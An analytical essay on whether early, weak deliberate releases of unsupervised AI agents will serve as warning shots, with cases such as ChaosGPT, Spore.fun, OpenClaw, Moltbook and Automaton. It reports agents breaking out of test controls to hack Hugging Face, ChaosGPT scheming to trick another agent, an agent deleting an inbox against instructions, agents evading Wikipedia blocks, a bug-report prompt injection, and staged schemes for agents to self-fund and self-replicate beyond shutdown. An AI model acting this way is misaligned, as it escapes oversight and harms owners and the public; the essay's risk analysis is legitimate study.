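# Deliberately released AI agents as early warnings

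## What a deliberate release is, and the argument that early ones will warn us

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Most agents work for someone who checks on them at least occasionally. But some people have set agents running with nobody in charge, and others plan to. In 2026 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reported meeting people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who said they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. A swarm is a group of agents that work together. A self-sovereign agent pays for its own computing and can keep running without human help.

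Ball gives two motives. Some of these people see the release as a kind of performance art. Others believe, fanatically in his view, that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. Because he names nobody and gives no numbers, his report is weak evidence that anyone could carry out a release, though it is good evidence that some people intend to.

Plans like these alarm many people, but a hopeful view is that the first people to try will have weak agents, which will fail publicly. Those failures will frighten everyone else into building defences and passing laws before a release could be catastrophic. This argument depends on several separate claims, and on a few words that people use loosely.

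### How a few lines of code make an agent

A language model on its own only continues text, and it keeps no memory of the exchange. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison explains how a surrounding program, the harness, turns the model into an agent. The harness starts with a message that lists the available tools and how to call each one. When the model's output contains a call, the harness executes it (by running a command or fetching a web page, for example) and adds the result to the text. It then feeds the whole record back to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Willison thinks a simple version takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives a similar recipe in *Build an autonomous agent using this simple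 recipe* and describes the resulting agent as "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable".

The first such program to become famous was AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards built in 2023. It used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to list tasks, rank them and carry them out, with an external memory to keep track. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT* (2023), found that it had so far accomplished almost nothing. It strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left things half done. Even so, someone had already made a version called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity.

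So releasing an agent requires a model and barely any programming, but no laboratory. Who can stop the agent afterwards depends on which model is used.

A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers. The harness may run on a user's laptop, but every step of the loop sends a request to the provider, which can refuse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to the provider: it can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, revoke a user's access or discontinue the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model independently. The company can't use any of these controls on a downloaded copy, and it can't recall the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but a motivated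 person can still find a copy elsewhere. Removing the safeguards is also far easier with an open-weight model than with a hosted one.

Even an open-weight model has to run on a computer that somebody owns. Language models are expensive to run compared with other software, and Ball regards the need to find and pay for computing power as the one built-in limit on how far agents could multiply. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels by which an agent might escape that limit.

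At the first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can end the operation by switching off the process. At the second, the agent covers its own costs. Qu and colleagues write this condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever runs the server can still shut the agent down, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent buys new servers and copies itself onto them, and the line of copies survives if new ones appear faster than people can take old ones down. At the fourth, the agent also rewrites its own methods as platforms find ways to block it. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach", because what the developer wants no longer matters. They think such agents are possible in the near term.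 They also add two motives to Ball's, suggesting that a developer might release an agent for profit or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of Bitcoin.

A person can release an agent at any of these levels, but it may not reach the level they intended. Someone who tries to launch an unstoppable swarm, the fourth level, may end up with a program that stops when the credit card paying for it expires.

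### What counts as a deliberate release

A deliberate release happens when a person knowingly sets an agent running with little or no supervision. The definition depends on the person's choice, so the agent's goal can be malicious, commercial or silly, and the agent may follow its instructions exactly throughout.

An escape is different from a deliberate release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". As Ball points out, the weights never left OpenAI's machines, so someone could have shut the agents down as a last resort. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut sorts such conduct into four types: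 breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration from the inside. He counts the first two as having already happened and the last two as hypothetical. An agent needs some skill to break out of a guarded environment but none to be released by its owner, which is one reason to expect deliberate releases from people whose agents are not very good.

Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes an agent that, in February 2026, wrote a derogatory post about a software developer who had rejected its code. Whether such an episode counts as misbehaviour or deliberate release depends on how much supervision the owner meant to keep. An owner who sets an agent to work and then stops monitoring it has come close to releasing it, and some cases will not fit cleanly into either category.

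A product launch is easier to tell apart from a deliberate release. The company also intends its agent to run, but it monitors how customers use the agent, fixes faults and can withdraw it. Publishing a model's weights does not count as releasing an agent, because the weights do nothing until somebody runs them in a loop and gives them a goal.

In FAI's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), Samuel Hammond drew an early distinction between an AI that develops harmful goals by itself and an obedient AI that a human asks to do harm. He thought the second danger needed far fewer assumptions, and that people would unleash harmful agents "just because". He imagined a jilted man who sends a bot to torment his former girlfriend, telling it to avoid detection and make copies of itself. The bot never disobeys him, but by the time he regrets sending it, it is running on thousands of computers and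 he cannot call it back.

### Failed releases and warning shots

A failed release is a deliberate release that falls short of its aim or that someone stops. The term refers only to what happened to the agent, so a release can count as failed whether or not anyone learned from it.

"Warning shot", by contrast, describes an event by its effect on people. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an influential definition: an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. He specified that the event would have to change the minds of more than half of those who were then sceptical. One reply called this a high bar, since by the same standard even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot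 for worse pandemics. A more usable definition, which sets no fixed share, is a failure short of catastrophe that leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind.

On either definition, nobody can identify a warning shot from the event alone. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug with an easy fix. Gwern adds that someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has promised very little, because they will count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

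The incidents of 2026 support his view. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. But The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers long sceptical of such fears, revised some of their assumptions after the incidents but did not accept them as evidence that humans are losing control of AI. The break-in was also less new than the reaction to it suggested. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written that August, recalls that in April the AI company Anthropic had disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that a model had escaped onto the open internet. Hardly anyone reacted. The two events were not equally serious, but they were similar enough to show that a failure does not always serve as a warning.

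### The argument in five links

Several people have described the hope that failures will come early and teach us something, though not all of them share it. Gwern, who doesn't, reports two reasons for it. One is that weak models will try and fail many times before any model is strong enough to do real damage. The other is the unilateralist's curse, which means that when many people can each take a step alone, the boldest will take it even if the rest think it unwise. Mowshowitz made a policy argument in 2023 that because people were certain to turn models into agents, they should start with the weak models of the day. He thought this would give the world "fire alarms" and chances to correct its mistakes. It would also avoid an agent overhang, a gap between what existing models could do as agents and what the agents built so far actually do.

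A broader version of the argument covers AI accidents of every kind. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) rejects this version, in which smaller disasters will come before a really big one and show the public that the people who worried were right. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some AI security experts had thought that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough pressure for regulation. The phrase refers to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station.

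There is more reason to expect early warnings from deliberate releases than from escapes. Kokotajlo doubted that a failed AI takeover would serve as a warning. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between systems too stupid to scare anyone and systems too clever to fail, and he expected a system in that range to wait for a better chance. But a person who releases an agent chooses when to do it, and someone who wants to stage a piece of performance art this year has no reason to wait for an agent that would succeed.

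Written out in full, the argument has five links.

1. The first deliberate releases involve weak agents. They fall well short of the danger threshold, meaning the capability at which a released agent could keep running and do grave harm despite a determined effort to stop it.
2. These releases fail where others can see them, and observers trace the failures to an AI agent rather than to, say, a human criminal.
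3. People take the failures as signs of worse to come.
4. Institutions act on that belief. Governments pass and enforce rules, and companies change what they sell and how they guard it.
5. They act in time, so that the measures are working before anyone releases an agent past the danger threshold.

If all five hold, the world will have prepared for a catastrophic agent by the time somebody can release one. The time available for preparing, called the response window, runs from the first failed release that people recognise as a warning to the first release past the danger threshold.

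The conclusion holds only if every link in the chain does. If people see a failed release, understand it and are frightened by it, but their governments do nothing, they are no safer than if they had never heard of it. Even if each link has a four in five chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that they all hold is about one in three.

But the argument needs only one failed release to teach a lesson, as long as it comes early, and weak agents may give the world many tries. How much those extra tries are worth depends largely on the strength of two objections from Gwern. The first is that a weak agent's failure will look amateurish, even adorable, so people will laugh it off as a stunt. The second is that people will get used to repeated failures, so each one will move them less than the last.

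## Why the first releases would be weak, and when they would not be

Launching an agent is easy enough that many people can do it. They disagree about how dangerous a release would be, and some hardly care, so the least cautious will go first. A performance artist, for example, would get a good story even from a swarm that collapses within a week. So somebody will probably try each new model soon after it comes out, including the ones that aren't good enough to succeed. If models improve gradually, the early attempts will fall well short of the danger threshold.

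### The unilateralist's curse

The claim that the least cautious go first has a mathematical form. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N people who could each take a step that affects everybody. The step's true value, V*, is negative, so nobody should take it, but nobody knows V*. Each person makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one person errs by enough to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is

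P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Then p, the chance that any one person acts, is about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is about one half in a group of four and 97% in a group of twenty. The group's average estimate is accurate, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The example suggests that early releases of AI agents may not be harmless lessons. The curse makes it likely that someone will act before a sensible group would, but it doesn't make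 what they release weak. Early releases will be weak only if the agents available at the time are weak.

Someone will probably release an agent sooner than the formula implies. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants to serve the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But a performance artist may want the disruption, and could release an agent without misjudging its effects. And the people Ball met who believe that computation can never be unsafe will always err by being too optimistic.

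Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back, for example by asking how a majority of those able to act would vote. They concede that history doesn't clearly support this advice, since lone dissenters such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds a reply on that concession. The hope for early warnings depends on something similar being true of agents, with reckless people accidentally helping everyone else. It also implies that a campaign against releases could backfire, because it would mostly dissuade careful people. If it dissuaded enough people, there would be fewer early failures to learn from.

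### The case for building weak agents early

In 2023 two writers argued that people should want weak agents to come first. They meant agents in general, including those that work under supervision.

Mowshowitz, writing in April of that year, saw this as a fallback. His "Plan A" would have been to keep language models as tools that answer questions and pursue no goals, but he concluded from AutoGPT and ChaosGPT that people would not cooperate. "Plan B" was to build agents while they were still harmless, to avoid an agent overhang and the sudden arrival of highly capable agents. He also wanted experiments at every step to learn how much damage the agents could do.

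Later in 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put rough numbers on a similar idea. Companies were spending billions of dollars to make models larger. If they spent only millions on turning models into agents, easy improvements would be left undone until a later rush of investment made them all in a short time. Working on agents now would make some of those improvements earlier. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable.

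Christiano also thought that a day later on was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, or more, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying attention. On those figures the trade roughly breaks even, because the world loses a day and gets back half a day that is worth double. He leaned slightly towards thinking the trade beneficial, partly because an agent that works in steps people can read seemed safer to him than a larger model of equal ability. But he was reluctant to accelerate agents on purpose and advised others against it. He did favour publishing what existing agents could and couldn't do.

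Both arguments are now out of date, because companies have invested heavily in agents. According to the AI engineering publication Latent Space, an early version of the coding agent Devin succeeded at only about 15% of the tasks in one outside test. Near the end of 2024, with OpenAI's o1, models became capable of more than their harnesses let them do. Anthropic's Claude Code, which appeared in February 2025, was the first coding agent built to use that extra capability. So an overhang did open, and commercial competition began to close it within months.

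Christiano's optimism about safety has held up less well. He thought agents might become about as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). METR, the testing organisation that grew out of a project Christiano had encouraged, now routinely checks for it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how software and human reviewers look for reward hacks in the runs before METR publishes a result.

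### A simulation of premature attacks

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) simulated how overconfident actors tend to go first. The title refers to a player in a video-game clip who charges in before his team is ready. The simulated actors are misaligned AIs plotting to defeat humanity, so the simulation applies only by analogy to people who release AI agents.

The simplest version has a thousand such AIs. Each one estimates how many years it must prepare to have a good chance of winning (80%, say) and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. Over many runs, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to ten. This is again the unilateralist's curse, applied to estimates of time instead of value.

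The result depends on how many attackers there are. With ten, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years, which was still almost always too early. With only three, the first attacker had a decent chance of being ready.

titotal also tried a version in which new AIs appear over five years. The preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and their estimates become more accurate. In the median run the first attack came after 1.7 years, and the attacker was 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed. To make the AIs win, titotal had to stretch development over fifty years and start with AIs that needed a century to prepare. Those early AIs were overconfident, but they were still preparing when much better ones arrived that needed only a year. When titotal cut the initial century to seventy years, the first attack was premature again.

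titotal presents all this as illustration, and it has a gap even on its own terms. The simulation records when the first attack comes but doesn't work out whether it succeeds. An attacker who planned for an 80% chance and moved early has a smaller chance, which may not be close to zero.

titotal thinks the principle holds for malicious humans "to a lesser extent". Few people want to rule the world, so there may be only one or two plotters, and a single clumsy failure might reassure everyone. Smaller aims, such as seizing a company or robbing a vault, would attract more people and need less capable AI. People who release agents for show fit the principle better still, since they can go ahead without any estimate of their chances.

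The thousand AIs also make their mistakes independently, unlike would-be launchers, who read the same benchmark results and boasts and get each new model on the same day. If launchers all wrongly believe that current models are useless, for instance, they will all start late, and a thousand of them will be little better than one. On balance, the simulation gives some support to the first link, provided that there are at least ten or so launchers and that they make their judgements independently.

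### How many failures would come first

An illustrative calculation shows how many lessons the world might get. Suppose that people make four serious attempts a year, each with the best model they can get. Capability doubles every six months, and the danger threshold lies five doublings above the first attempts, which makes it 32 times their level. Two attempts fit into each doubling, so about ten failures come first, spread over two and a half years. In general,

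failures = attempts per year × years per doubling × doublings to the threshold

which here is 4 × 0.5 × 5 = 10. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Failures before the threshold | Time they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability doubles every 7 months | about 12 | 35 months |
| Every 6 months (the example above) | 10 | 30 months |
| Every 4.7 months | about 8 | 24 months |
| Every 3 months | 5 | 15 months |
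| Every 6 months, with an early jump of 3 doublings | 4 | 12 months |
| Every 6 months, with an early jump of 4 doublings | 2 | 6 months |

All of these figures are invented, but the doubling times are close to those researchers have measured. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster recently. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in just under three years, or one every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the same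 doubling time for hacking tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had estimated eight months only a few months earlier.

The pace may have risen again. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. At one leading company, Anthropic, progress has so far sped up instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's finding that the company's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the illustrative example, doubling the speed halves the number of failures to five.

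These measures are only proxies for a released agent's ability to survive. METR's tasks are tidy software tasks with clear success criteria, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above sixteen hours. A released agent would have to earn money, hide and recover while people tried to shut it down, and its ability to do this might grow faster or slower than its time horizon. The number of attempts could also change. If cheaper models let twice as many people try, there would be twice as many failures, but people would have no more time to act on them.

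Sudden jumps in capability are worse for the first link than fast but steady progress. If a single model release adds four doublings near the start, only one doubling of gradual progress remains before the threshold, and eight of the ten failures never happen. A late jump removes fewer failures but leaves a more misleading record. If it comes after three doublings, six failures have already happened, none by an agent with more than a quarter of the threshold capability, and the agent in the next attempt is past the threshold.

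It is hard to say whether jumps of that size happen. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, a model only two months older. But as Lee points out, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so the gain could be anything from zero to more than three doublings. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. Both are hosted models, so their providers could at least cut off a user who released an agent.

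### A patient launcher with money

The reasoning so far relies on launchers being in a hurry, and some may not be. Someone who wants a swarm to survive, and who can wait, might test it privately for a year, pay for servers in advance and release it only when it works. Ball reports that some of the people he met are well-resourced, which could let them prepare this way. Such a person would also learn from other people's failures which mistakes get an agent shut down.

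A single patient launcher doesn't break the first link, because impatient ones will still go first and fail. The link breaks if nearly everyone capable of a serious attempt is patient, which resembles titotal's case with three attackers. That seems unlikely while launching an agent is so cheap, but it becomes more likely if hasty attempts are so weak that nobody counts them as attempts at the same thing.

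### A strong model that anyone can download

A sudden jump in the capability of open-weight models would be more serious, because people who would release an agent right away would get the stronger model on the same day as those who would have waited for it. Once the weights are public, even a prankster has a strong agent, and no provider can switch it off. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, which protects against this because people usually see what a given level of capability can do before anyone can download it.

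That lag is now short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a public hosted model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch. When Moonshot first offered the model in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the leaders.

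Other measurements give a longer lag, especially for hacking, which a hostile agent would probably need. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a summary page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for general capability in May 2026 and six to seven months for hacking in October. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Overall, the lag is about three months by the shortest current estimate and perhaps six or seven for hacking.

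In the illustrative example, where capability doubles every six months, a four-month lag is worth two-thirds of a doubling, which would hardly change the number of failures. The lag is more useful as advance warning, and AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. But a lag of the same length covers more progress as AI speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's previous model was six months behind and wrote that the gap had fewer months in it than before, "but the months are denser now". Raschka's method also starts from publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

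Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a Mozilla study that lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader, while the best of any size scored three points below. A hobbyist therefore has a much weaker agent than the four-month lag in the headline implies, though a rich launcher doesn't face this limit. The hobbyist's disadvantage is also temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year or less.

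### Better tools for old models

The jump could also come from a much better harness, which could turn every model already downloaded into a stronger agent overnight. Mowshowitz and Christiano worried about this agent overhang, and the question is how much of it remains.

Tests of existing harnesses suggest that the overhang is modest for coding. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on fifty tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by no more than eight percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found more mixed results, with the same harness helping some models a lot while others gained little or even did worse. Neither result rules out a large overhang, since comparing today's harnesses can't show how good a future one might be. But they make it less likely that the first person to tinker with an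 old model would find a great deal of untapped ability.

However, for an agent that has to cover its own costs, using less text may matter more than solving more tasks. In Vats and Golev's tests, some harnesses used up to forty times as much text per solved task as others, and an agent's operator pays for text. An old model that runs out of money in a wasteful harness might break even in one that uses less text.

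## What deliberately released agents have done so far

People have released enough agents since 2022 to check how weak the early ones were. A few people set out to do harm, or said they did. Others wanted to find out whether an agent could support itself. Both kinds of release test the first link directly. Far more people run agents for everyday purposes and barely supervise them. Those agents cause plenty of trouble, but their owners pay the bills and usually want to keep control, so we can learn little from the mishaps about how long an agent could last alone.

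### The 4chan bots and ChaosGPT

The earliest case involved programs too simple to count as AI agents. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning expert with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. He then ran bots that used the model to post there. The bots had no goal and no tools, and could only write posts in the style of the board. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, reported that ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, or about once a minute each, and produced a tenth of everything on the board.

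Many users thought the bots were people, perhaps a team working for a government. Many of the bots' posts were blank, which revealed that they were bots. The model had learned from users who posted a picture without any text, but the bots couldn't attach pictures. After Kilcher took the bots down, users kept accusing each other of being bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than a thousand times before the company restricted access.

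The harm is hard to measure. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, thought the posts might have pushed some reader over the edge, while Kilcher complained that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm.

ChaosGPT was a version of AutoGPT from April 2023. Its anonymous maker gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal. It was a full agent that could browse the web, save files, execute code and call on other agents, and its "continuous" mode let it carry on without asking permission.

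The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* states that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official interface, rather than on the stronger GPT-4 that AutoGPT is best known for using. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) mentions GPT-3.5 only as the model behind a helper agent, so the main agent could have used GPT-4, but The Decoder's explicit statement is better evidence. OpenAI hosts both models, so it could have cut ChaosGPT off in either case.

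ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It concluded that it needed more power to get such a weapon, and that the way to gain power was to manipulate people on Twitter, using only legal means. It also asked the helper agent to research weapons. When the helper replied that it was interested only in peace, ChaosGPT planned to trick it into ignoring its instructions. That didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. A day after its maker posted a video of this, Vice reported that the agent's total effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

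The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do anything more harmful than post tweets.

ChaosGPT may also be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could have done at the time. Serious criminals have reason to keep control of their tools. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, describes a Russian-speaking hacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. A person directed that attack, so it wasn't a deliberate release, but it did far more damage than ChaosGPT. If serious attackers usually prefer to keep control, most early releases meant to harm will come from pranksters, and those releases will be weaker than the models of the day would allow.

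### Spore.fun, and agents that sell their own coins

The next releases came from cryptocurrency, which suits agents because anyone who holds a wallet's secret key can spend from it, with no bank account or proof of identity. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes an early example, Truth Terminal. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey set it up as performance art and let it run an account on X. Its absurd and provocative posts won it a large audience and $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. The market value of GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency associated with it, peaked at $1 billion in December 2024.

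That same month Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which supplies computing power in exchange for cryptocurrency, launched Spore.fun. They wanted agents that would fund themselves, reproduce and evolve. Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. The agent opened an account on X when it started up and issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency with no value beyond what speculators will pay for it. It used the proceeds to rent computing power and posted constantly to keep people interested.

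If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the software created a child agent with small random changes to its settings. The agent was programmed to delete itself if the coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days. The copying was a fixed routine, so the language model didn't have to work out how to do it.

The original agent had thirteen descendants over four generations. On 18 May 2025 the original was the only one still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. By then it had kept itself funded for nearly five months, longer than any other agent described here has been shown to. But it had sold nothing that people would want for its own sake, and its income depended on a craze for meme coins.

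The descendants ran into problems that the developers hadn't foreseen. Trading bots known as snipers bought up each new coin at launch, before ordinary buyers could. This wiped out one generation, and the developers needed two rounds of fixes to deal with it. People also discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, it would fill an agent's memory and the agent would start repeating it too.

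The agents were also less independent than their sealed processors made them seem. X limits how often an account can post and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative, and the developers had a killswitch for every agent. The harm was financial, as some traders made large gains from the coins and others presumably lost money.

The original Spore.fun agent reached the second level of Qu and colleagues' scale, where an agent covers its costs but somebody can still switch it off. The family as a whole copied itself, which defines the third level, but it did not persist as copying was supposed to let it do. Its members disappeared faster than new ones replaced them, although nobody was making a determined effort to remove them.

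### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw brought loosely supervised agents to a much wider public. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as free software that runs on the user's computer and works with the language model they choose. A timer called the heartbeat starts the agent at regular intervals to check for tasks, so it can act without anyone prompting it. Users commonly give it access to their email, calendar, files and passwords.

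Krebs on Security collected some examples. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found hundreds of OpenClaw installations that exposed their control panels to the internet, letting strangers read the owners' messages and passwords.

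In another case, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report, and an AI system belonging to the coding tool Cline followed it. The attack installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. This was closer to a deliberate release than the other incidents, because the attacker knowingly put agents on machines where nobody had agreed to supervise them.

Moltbook began when the developer Matt Schlicht told an OpenClaw agent to build a discussion site for other agents. In less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which posted over 100,000 messages, founded a mock religion about lobsters and set up a pornography site for robots. Some found a bug in the site's code and wrote a fix. However, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the accounts to about 17,000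 people.

Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and alter Moltbook's database, which contained access keys for all 1.5 million agents and more than 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook's makers fixed the flaw quickly after Wiz told them. Until then, an intruder could have planted instructions in posts that large numbers of agents would read. Any agent that obeyed would have acted with its owner's passwords and at its owner's expense.

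Hijacking other people's agents is a way to get a large swarm that is not covered by the argument for early warnings. The hijacker needs no money for computing and no agent that can earn enough to run itself. The swarm wouldn't last, since the owners could switch their machines off, but it could do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

Some loosely supervised agents have also turned up on sites where nobody wanted them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that edited Wikipedia in early 2026. When volunteers blocked it, it complained, and it gave its operator's full name without being asked. Editors also blocked a second suspected agent, reported in March, that had ignored warnings and routed its edits through home internet connections, a common way to disguise where traffic comes from.

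### Conway's Automaton

Automaton, from February 2026, is the clearest attempt yet to build a self-sovereign agent. Its creator, Sigil Wen, published the code for anyone to use. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet when it first starts and follows an opening instruction from whoever launched it. It can run commands, publish websites, buy domain names and edit its own code. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and does less, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

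A successful automaton can rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet, write an opening instruction and start a copy of itself. A built-in "constitution" forbids it to harm, deceive or spam anyone, even to survive. An automaton can't edit this text, but a person who downloads the code could rewrite it before launch.

Automatons run on Conway Cloud, Wen's own service, which takes payment in cryptocurrency and requires no account or identification. Its models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which are hosted, and Kimi K2.5, which is open-weight. An automaton therefore has no human sponsor with a credit card, but it still depends on the company that runs the cloud. Copies on the same cloud give little protection against a shutdown, because that company could stop them all.

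Wen claimed that thousands of automatons were already running, according to *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of a February 2026 interview. He was vague about which of them made money and how, arguing that an agent with a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards, which suggests that the agents had a sponsor after all. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a sympathetic account from the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, noted that nobody had yet verified whether the service worked at any meaningful scale.

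Each automaton is supposed to register its identity on Base, a blockchain that also hosts many other agent projects. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,985 agents registered there by 13 May 2026. Only 15% of them, or about 7,600, had a valid description and offered any service, and 37% had never had a description. The paper didn't count automatons separately, but its figures are a good reason to distrust any claim that rests on the number of registrations.

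One automaton's account suggests how hard it was for these agents to fund themselves. Tiphis published *Surviving as an AI Agent* in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had been running for more than 230 hours, or about ten days, and had $7.61 left. The post listed several ways of earning money that "actually work" but gave no income figures, and it ended with a request for tips. Fortune Cat had also started 371 worker agents, all of which had since stopped. Many were meant to be short-lived, but others failed because of network faults or because they ran out of credit, which stops an agent without anyone having to find it and shut it down.

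Build or Die, a similar platform, keeps a list called *The Graveyard* of 66 agents that had stopped by May 2026, usually because their deposit ran out, though users shut some down. One agent woke 950 times to offer its service and never had a customer. Another spent $2.61 building a site where people were supposed to earn five dollars for watching an advertisement. Many agents got stuck repeating the same step, and others finished something that nobody wanted to buy. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't show what share failed.

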